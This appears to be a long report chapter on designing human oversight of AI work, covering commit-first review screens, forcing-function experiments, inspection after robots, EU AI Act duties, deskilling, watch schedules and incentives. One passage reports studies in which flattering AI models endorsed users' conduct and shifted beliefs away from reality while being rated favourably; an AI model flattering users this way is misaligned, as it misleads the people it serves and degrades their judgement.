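The redesigned review screen still shows the case worker a finished draft before she has thought about the claim, which can anchor her judgement to the AI's. A designer could instead have the AI wait for her view, help only when she asks, ask her questions, or set out the evidence without choosing a side. Each option changes how much of the thinking she does herself, even if the model stays the same.

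### Four ways of offering help

In the first pattern, the operator reads the case and records a decision before the AI's answer appears, then keeps or changes her decision. If the two answers differ, she has a specific reason to look again. But an operator who knows the AI's answer is coming may type anything to reveal it. If operators' first answers become faster and less accurate over several weeks, they are probably doing this.

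When help comes only on request, the person works alone until she presses a button. This avoids unwanted advice, which can provoke resistance when it contradicts someone's first idea. But it depends on people knowing when they need help. An operator who has confidently misread a payslip won't press the button, and a less confident colleague may press it every time.

An AI can also help by asking questions. It asks about a point the decision depends on, then bases its next question on the person's answer. The person does the reasoning, but the AI can ask only about points it has identified as doubtful, so its questions may draw the person's attention away from a mistake the AI has not noticed.

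In the last pattern, the person proposes an answer, the AI lists the evidence for and against it, and the person weighs that evidence and decides. The lists can reveal facts the person overlooked, but if they are similar in length, they may make a clear case look balanced.

### Making people think before they see advice

"Cognitive forcing functions" are measures that interrupt quick, habitual judgements. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of the idea with AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether the AI is reliable and rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation.

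The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, and others had no AI. The researchers also tested three forcing designs:

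- On demand: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw the advice after 30 seconds.

The following results are for identifying the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
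| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show which one to choose.

Accuracy on all questions barely changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the scored questions. Accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%, by a rough calculation from the averages. Some people may have stuck with their own wrong answers, and some in the on-demand group may never have asked for advice.

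This drawback matters more when the AI is better. Suppose forced thinking had the same effects on 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. People would answer correctly in about two more of the ten cases where the AI was wrong, but incorrectly in about 50 more of the 990 cases where it was right. That would be worthwhile only if missing an AI error did at least 26 times as much harm as getting a correct output wrong. Experts might get far fewer correct outputs wrong, so these figures don't predict results in a real job, but they are a reason to reserve forced thinking for cases where a missed error would be serious.

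Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the more effective designs less, though the average difference was small. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants rated immediate advice 3.78 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.62, a gap that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence for a trade-off between liking and effectiveness is correlational. Participants who liked or trusted a system more were less accurate when it was wrong. Disliking a system may have made people more careful, but catching its mistakes may also have made them like it less.

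People who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among everyone else, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount on the simpler question of which ingredient to replace, so it is too early to conclude that forcing works only for people who enjoy demanding thought.

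The researchers measured liking, trust and difficulty, but not motivation to do the task. A design that catches more errors in its first month may not keep doing so if operators come to resent it.

### Commenting on a person's own reasoning

An AI can also comment on a person's reasoning instead of offering its own answer. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people using a simulated trading platform. Participants could choose from 31 funds to adjust a portfolio for a fictional investor, a cautious 40-year-old planning to invest for about ten years.

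Every participant used two assistants. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy. ExtendAI asked participants to describe what they planned to change and why, then returned their text with its comments added in bold. Someone who planned to buy a technology fund to spread the risk might learn from these comments that their existing funds already held many of the same companies.

With ExtendAI, participants built slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. ExtendAI also fitted more easily into their own thinking, while RecommendAI offered more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preference depended partly on their expertise and how they liked to make decisions.

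A related paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), reports that participants seemed to feel more ownership of decisions they made with ExtendAI. With RecommendAI, they tended to blame the AI when the outcome disappointed them. An operator who sees a bad decision as the AI's fault has less reason to prevent the next one. But the study was small and had no planted errors, so it doesn't show that ExtendAI would help people catch an AI's mistakes.

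The paper also suggests that help works best once a person has a rough idea and is still weighing it up. Earlier recommendations can get people started, but may keep them from thinking independently. In a review job, the case worker could write one sentence about how she would decide the claim before she sees the AI's comments. If she had to write a full explanation 60 times a day, she would probably end up repeating the same one.

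### Evidence without a verdict

Some tasks are hard because the relevant facts are scattered. Reicherts and colleagues describe research with pilots who had to choose an airport. The pilots could interpret the information well enough but had trouble bringing it together. An AI that displayed the relevant facts throughout the task and highlighted problems at nearby airports was more acceptable to them than one that recommended an airport, and it led to less overreliance. Combining this support with recommendations led to faster decisions.

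One experiment compared three kinds of AI advice on a simple text classification task. One AI recommended an answer, a second presented the evidence for and against each possible answer, and a third argued against the person's preferred choice. Each kind of advice had advantages and disadvantages, and recommending an answer was not always best.

An AI that always argues against the operator could become tiresome, and the operator could learn to ignore it. But if it argues only when it has found real evidence, its silence becomes a sign of approval. The designer could have it always list the facts it checked and add an objection only when it has one.

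### The AI as a colleague

In the grading workshops, participants wanted to exchange views with other operators and with the AI itself. Some evidence suggests they might enjoy this. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) cites a study in which people felt better when they saw an AI as a teammate instead of a tool. In another, work felt more meaningful with an AI teammate and less meaningful with an AI superior.

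However, a pleasant AI can impair people's judgement. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a friendly or helpful AI to a highly skilled one. In another study, data analysts favoured suggestions that matched their own analysis. Operators are supposed to notice when the AI is wrong, and warmth and agreement make that harder. They might even feel rude rejecting the work of a "colleague", though neither study tested this.

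The AI can explain how it reached a figure, answer questions and acknowledge a correction, as a helpful colleague would, without having a human name or face. Buçinca and colleagues cite advice to avoid features that encourage people to treat robots as human, because such features can lead to too much trust. Other operators remain important too, since people value support from human coworkers more than support from AI, according to a study that Ghosh and colleagues review.

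How much initiative the AI takes also affects how people see their role. Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 participants videos of a team leader working with colleagues and an AI in a meeting. Across the videos, the AI varied in competence and in how readily it acted without being asked. Participants generally gave higher ratings for ownership, meaning and satisfaction when the AI was less competent or less proactive. They were judging imagined work, so the result may not carry over to a real job.

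A designer can reduce the AI's initiative without making its answers worse. In an experiment with service robots, people preferred a robot that guessed what they needed and let them confirm the guess to one that made strong assumptions and suggested or took action. But more initiative can help when the task is to find things. In a study of video anonymisation, an AI that flagged more possible items helped people finish faster and miss fewer items than one that flagged only its highest-confidence detections.

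### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

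OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes between helping someone reflect on a decision and making it for them. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the person think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in practice to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance for hard cases.

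Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts people relying on an AI model in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, and the model can simply write the code. If the person does want to learn, finished code may not serve them. Anthropic also wants its Claude models to protect people's ability to reason for themselves.

For supervisory work, this test leaves out the people affected by the supervisor's decisions. A case worker might be happy, even on reflection, to let the AI decide every claim, while the families who depend on her independent judgement might object. The employer has to specify which judgements she must make herself, because a model that accounts only for her wishes may not protect those families.

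Most of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults that developers and users can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A benefits agency could therefore tell the model to withhold its conclusion until the case worker has recorded hers. Building this into the software would be safer, since a model may not follow the instruction every time.

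These documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Research on how models behave gives some reason for caution. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' conduct more often than human judges did, yet users preferred and trusted them more than less flattering models. Another study found real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs, values or actions came to match reality less well, yet they rated those conversations favourably. Neither study concerned operators, but both show why user ratings are a poor test of whether an AI supports independent judgement.

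An employer could run 60 realistic cases and count how often the AI reveals its conclusion too early. Even if it never does, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, so an important rule needs a larger test or a technical block. The employer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### One claim handled in two ways

Suppose a family receives housing payments as long as its income stays below $1,600 a month. Regular overtime counts towards the limit, but a one-off payment does not. The payslip for March shows $1,500 in wages and $300 in overtime.

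In the first version, the AI reads the file and presents a finished letter that stops the payments, with a note: "Income in March was $1,800, above the limit." The case worker adds up the two amounts, gets the same total and approves the letter. She has checked the arithmetic, but the AI has already made the important decision to count the overtime as regular income.

In the second version, she sees the payslips, the rule and the question "Does this family still qualify?" before the AI drafts a letter. She finds no overtime in January or February, and writes that the March payment looks like a one-off. The AI then lists the evidence on both sides. The earlier payslips support her view, but a letter from the employer mentions extra shifts until the summer. She phones the employer, learns that the company has cancelled the shifts, and decides that the payments should continue. The AI then drafts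 a letter based on her decision.

In the second version, the AI still helps by finding the employer's letter and writing the case worker's reply to the family, but she interprets the rule and settles the doubt. The open question at the start also matters, because if the AI had asked only whether $1,500 and $300 make $1,800, she would have been no better off than in the first version.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back help?

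Some operators will object that if an AI has an answer, it should give it. This objection is strong when the decision affects only the person asking. For example, an adult who wants a finished email should not have to write a draft first because a designer thinks the exercise would be good for them.

Supervisory work is different because operators make decisions on behalf of other people. The benefits agency asks the case worker for an independent view to protect families from errors, much as a bank might require two people to approve a large payment. This justifies asking her to commit first on some claims, but not deceiving her. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants in the wait condition read that the AI was processing the image, but the AI was simulated and the delay was deliberate. Employees who discovered that such a delay was deliberate would have good reason to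 feel manipulated.

The commit-first step also takes time. The case worker spends six minutes on each letter, so an extra 90 seconds would cut her daily output from 60 letters to 48. Using the step for only ten letters would take 15 minutes, the time she now spends on two or three letters. The agency could choose eight claims where a mistake would do the most harm and two at random, so that she also practises on ordinary cases. For the rest, she could choose whether to see the AI's answer first.

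In an emergency, the AI should give its warning immediately. A driver with two seconds to avoid a pedestrian has no time for questions, and a control-room operator facing a dangerous rise in pressure needs the alarm and the safest known response. In a simulator session or a review after the event, the AI can ask what the operator would have done.

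## Arranging shifts, practice, rewards and responsibility

A case worker can form her own view of a claim before she sees the AI's answer, but she won't keep doing it if her manager still expects 60 letters a day. Changing the screen or the AI can't fix that, because the employer decides who supervises the AI, how they train, how long they work without a break and what earns them a bonus.

### Choosing the supervisor

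Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations give oversight to people who have the expertise to evaluate the AI's output and who don't benefit when it is approved. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A team leader whose bonus depends on clearing a backlog, for example, has a reason to approve doubtful letters. The proposals draw on earlier research and have not been tested in a trial.

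Supervisors also need to know what they may do without asking permission. The benefits agency could write into the job description that a case worker can correct or stop any letter, and can pause a whole type of letter if she finds the same serious error three times in a day. The number three is arbitrary, but with a written rule she doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a problem is bad enough to justify annoying her manager.

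The daily target has to allow time for using this authority. At six minutes a letter, 60 letters take six hours. Suppose one draft in 20 raises a doubt that takes a 20-minute phone call to settle. The average then rises to seven minutes a letter, so a realistic target for the same six hours is 51 letters. If the agency leaves the target at 60, each phone call puts her further behind, and she will learn to make fewer calls.

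The reviewer's standing matters because other people have to act on what she finds. If the technical team can ignore her reports, she has authority only over individual letters. The agency could have a reviewer attend the meetings where the team decides which faults to fix, and count review work towards promotion so that good staff don't avoid it.

### Inspecting after a robot

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In human teams, it is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague already performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Someone who checks a reliable machine's output may face all three conditions at once.

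Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this effect in 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Each picture was blurry except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record which parts each student uncovered. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five of the last 24.

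Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They inferred this without measuring mental effort. Such a lapse would resemble the one in the test-track experiment, where drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

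The evidence is fairly weak. The reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The experiment also had no group that worked after a human inspector, so it can't separate loafing from trust. The students may have relaxed because they had a partner, or because the robot's perfect record gave them no reason to expect unmarked defects. The partner's record seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no loafing when people worked with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people work harder.

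A less attentive second check is still worth having. If the rates from the experiment applied to 10,000 defects, the robot would miss about 520. A second inspector who searched as well as the students working alone would miss about 80 of those 520, and one who searched like the robot's partners would miss about 180. A person inspecting without a robot would miss about 2,000 of the 10,000.

An employer can try to recover some of the lost attention by giving the inspector a contribution that is clearly hers. For example, the software could hide the robot's marks on a tenth of the boards and show her how she did on those. Asking her to take more responsibility is less promising, since the students already felt responsible. A minimum search time would not help either, because the students who worked with the robot searched for as long as everyone else.

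### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, part of this is becoming a legal duty. The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers.

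The provider has a related duty under the European Commission's *Article 14* to supply the deployer with a system that lets overseers understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no maximum watch, minimum time per case or rule about bonuses. An agency could train its case workers well and still give them too little time to use the training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a case worker who understands the bias may still approve a letter because 20 more are waiting.

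An amendment adopted in July 2026 changed when these duties begin. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
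| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Providers and deployers also already have a duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended Article 4 does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy that article without preparing anyone to catch an AI's mistakes.

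### Training with less automation

New supervisors may learn more if the AI does less at first. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua and colleagues (2024) trained 102 people to do a quality control task with an AI. The AI either selected the decision (full automation) or gave advice and let the trainee decide (partial automation).

In one experiment, full automation reduced trainees' sense of autonomy, self-determined motivation and engagement in the task, and they acquired less skill. People who had trained with partial automation adapted better when the AI failed. The experiment can't show that they adapted better because they were more motivated, since they also got more practice at making the decision.

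For the benefits agency, this suggests introducing the AI in steps. New case workers could spend two weeks deciding claims and writing letters themselves, then two weeks with an AI that finds documents but does not recommend an answer. They would start reviewing finished drafts in the fifth week. The order follows from the experiment, but the number of weeks is a guess. The agency should delay the next step for anyone who still makes serious mistakes.

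Trainees also need to learn how the AI fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice when their attention is slipping. The agency could use past drafts for this, including some correct ones that look suspicious, so that people don't learn to reject anything unusual.

### Regular work without the AI

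Skills can fade after training if people stop using them. Some of the best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

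The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and a fall that large would be unlikely by chance alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would have AI or when, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain part of the change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

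| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their results before and after they had it did not differ reliably after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the countries' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the later unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp.

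Both studies used detection as a measure of skill, and neither measured motivation. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI may have become less able to see them, or may be trying less hard because unaided work now feels tedious. Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, but it may do little for a doctor who resents working without AI.

Neither study shows how much unaided practice is enough. If the case worker handles two whole claims a day herself, as suggested earlier, she will complete about 40 a month. Experts could grade a few of these each quarter without knowing who wrote them, and the agency could increase the practice if quality falls. Operators who monitor a plant or vehicle can practise in a simulator, where they should take control rather than watch a demonstration.

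### How long people should watch

The usual advice is to watch a quiet display for no more than about half an hour. It goes back to Mackworth's radar research, which also showed that alternating half-hour periods of watching and rest kept performance close to its starting level. In *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim applies the half-hour limit to controllers of upper airspace, where aircraft change altitude less often and there is less to do. But the figure is only an average from laboratory tasks.

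Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used four months of data from real airport shifts on how often security staff spotted fictional threats in X-ray images of real bags. When many bags were coming through, detection got worse the longer staff spent at the screen, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. EU aviation rules allow screeners to review a continuous flow of images for up to 20 minutes at a time, normally followed by at least 10 minutes away from them.

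How people spend a break also matters. In *Rest Is Best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a monitoring task with either rest or a different task, and rest restored performance better. Moving an operator from one screen to another may relieve boredom, but the operator is still working. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, which can also maintain skill, though this rotation should not replace breaks.

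Shorter watches mean more handovers, and information can be lost at each one. If operators need as long as Bainbridge's manual controllers did to form a picture of the process, changing them every 20 minutes could mean that they leave just as they begin to understand it. Airport screeners don't have this problem, because each bag is largely independent of the last.

### A timetable for a four-hour watch

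The following example is for two operators, Ana and Ben, who supervise a mostly automated process that needs somebody watching at all times.

| Time | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Watches | Reads the previous shift's log |
| 0:30–1:00 | Rests | Watches |
| 1:00–1:30 | Watches | Rests |
| 1:30–2:00 | Practises manual control in the simulator | Watches |
| 2:00–2:30 | Watches | Practises manual control in the simulator |
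| 2:30–3:00 | Rests | Watches |
| 3:00–3:30 | Watches | Rests |
| 3:30–4:00 | Writes notes and briefs the next crew | Watches |

The person taking over returns five minutes early, and the two look at the display together. The person leaving points out anything unusual and says what to expect next.

Some of these intervals have better support than others:

- The 30-minute watches and the 30-minute rests have experimental support from Mackworth's work. Nothing shows that 30 minutes is better than 25 or 40 for this particular process.
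- The use of real rest in two of the gaps has some support from Helton and Russell. Putting other work in the remaining gaps is a compromise between rest and the need for practice.
- The five-minute overlap is a judgement. A slow chemical process may need 15 minutes, and a simple one may need only two.
- One simulator session per watch is also a judgement, as is the length of the whole watch.

If taking over requires a long briefing, hour-long watches may be safer, with the second operator staying in the room. At night, the employer may need to shorten the watches again because of fatigue.

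This arrangement needs two people, and many employers would like to pay for only one. A single operator still needs breaks, so the employer must either provide cover or ensure the process can wait in a safe state. The case worker's job is easier to schedule because unapproved letters stay in the queue. She can stop when she notices she is skimming, as long as the target allows it.

### Fictional threats in airport screening

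Breaks can restore attention, but they don't give an operator more to find. Airports have tried to solve that problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real. A message then reveals that the threat was fictional or, if the screener didn't respond, that they missed a fictional threat.

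People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which is a good reason to show screeners threats more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Fictional threats are test items planted to change screeners' behaviour. They raise the rate at which screeners find something, give them immediate feedback and let managers measure detection.

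Airports have used the technique for years, which shows that an employer can run it in a busy workplace but not how much it improves detection. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar screeners working with and without the fictional threats. Screeners may learn to recognise images they have seen before, or small flaws in how the software blends them into the bag. They would then get better at finding the fictional threats without getting better at finding real ones.

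When targets are more common, people also become more willing to report one, which leads to more false alarms. Airport screeners search more bags unnecessarily, and benefits agency staff hold back more correct letters. An employer has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable before it adds more planted items.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss test items. A break is harmless after a single miss, but retraining would be an overreaction.

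### Questions and prompts during quiet periods

Nobody should insert a false aircraft into a live air traffic display, so researchers have tried asking controllers questions instead. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, had eight university staff and students supervise a simulated, fully automated air traffic system. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen. Participants had 30 seconds to answer, and a counter showed how many they had got right.

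The easier questions were about facts and what they meant, such as whether a particular aircraft was heavy. The harder questions also asked participants to predict events, such as how soon a conflict between two aircraft would become critical. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped and participants had to control the aircraft themselves.

Participants' workload rose less sharply at the takeover if they had been answering the harder questions, especially after the longer wait, but they were not reliably better at controlling the aircraft. The experiment had no condition without questions, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. An alarm announced the failure, so the experiment did not test whether the questions helped people notice the failure themselves.

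Kim and colleagues concluded that the questions were probably too distracting to use at work and might be more useful in training. Participants found some of the harder questions unclear and guessed the answers. The questions also gave them no practice in directing aircraft, which may be why their control did not improve.

In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski tested a different kind of help for drivers, a system that told them what was coming up and how the car would behave, such as by warning of a motorway entrance ahead. Seven people drove a simulator with this system and with a simpler one that only sounded an alert when they looked away for too long. They also had small tasks to do on a tablet.

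Drivers felt more aware of events with the descriptions, rating their awareness 6.5 out of 7 compared with 4.8. But while the automation was on, they looked away from the road 60% of the time, compared with 52% with the simpler system. They watched the road more in the seconds before they took over (77% against 58%). The two systems had different rules about how long a driver could look away, which may explain part of the difference.

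These drivers may have used the messages as a substitute for watching, which works only when the system can predict what is coming. At Tempe, the car's software failed to predict the pedestrian's path, so a similar system might not have given the operator a useful message. Prompts that depend on the same sensors and software as the automation will often fail when it does.

Games also carry the risk that operators may give most of their attention to the score instead of the job. A game has a clear goal, quick feedback and a steady supply of small challenges, all of which the real task lacks. An unrelated puzzle would keep an operator awake but teach them nothing about the plant. A better question is "Which tank will reach its limit first?", because the operator has to look at the right readings to answer it and can later see whether the prediction was correct.

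Even a relevant question in the game should disappear as soon as something needs attention, and operators should lose no points for ignoring one to deal with a real problem. A public league table would be a mistake because it would make operators care more about their scores than about the plant. The employer should judge the game by how well operators handle simulated failures, since higher scores may only show that they have become better at the game.

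### When rewards reduce motivation

Employers may prefer to pay people for staying attentive. The usual objection is that rewards destroy intrinsic motivation, and its main support is the meta-analysis of 128 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), mentioned earlier. In a typical experiment, people worked on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward, and the researchers then measured how long they continued once they were free to stop.

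The meta-analysis measured the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations:

| What people received | Effect on free-choice persistence |
|---|---|
| A reward for taking part in the task | −0.40 |
| A reward for completing the task | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing the task well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.28 means that about 61% of unrewarded people persisted more than the average person rewarded for doing well. Unexpected rewards did no clear harm. Self-determination theory explains this pattern by proposing that a reward weakens people's autonomy if it feels controlling, whereas praise can strengthen their sense of competence.

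Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, disputed the general conclusion. Their own meta-analysis found that rewards reduced motivation when the task was interesting and people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. Rewards tied to the level of performance left motivation unchanged or raised it. The teams disagree partly because they sorted the experiments into types of reward differently.

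The two sides disagree much less about dull tasks. Deci, Koestner and Ryan based their main conclusions on interesting tasks, because rewards can't undermine interest that people never had. Cameron and colleagues found that rewards for low-interest tasks increased the time people chose to spend on them. The objection that rewards undermine interest therefore has little force against a bonus for watching a steady control panel.

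A bonus can still do harm in other ways. These experiments measured interest and persistence, but not whether people accepted the purpose of a task. An operator who watches carefully to protect the public could come to see the work as something done for the bonus, and become less careful if the employer withdraws it. Many supervisory jobs also include some interesting work. Paying the case worker for each claim she investigates herself would reward the part she already enjoys, where the risk to her motivation is greatest.

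The amount paid for each result can matter more than any of this. Suppose the agency pays a case worker $5 for every real error she catches and 50 cents for every letter she completes beyond 60 a day. The AI makes errors in 1% of its drafts. If she spends six minutes on each letter, she completes 60 a day, and if she catches 80% of the errors, she earns an average of $2.40 a day in bonuses. If she spends five minutes on each, she completes 72 and earns $6 for the extra 12. Even if she then catches only 40% of the errors, she earns about $1.44 more for those, so hurrying roughly triples her bonus.

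Removing the speed bonus would help, but paying her for each error would still give her a reason to report trivial ones. A steady wage that reflects the job's responsibility avoids both problems. The agency can also praise specific work, for example by telling her that her phone call to an employer kept a family from losing its payments. This costs almost nothing and gives her accurate information about whether her work made a difference.
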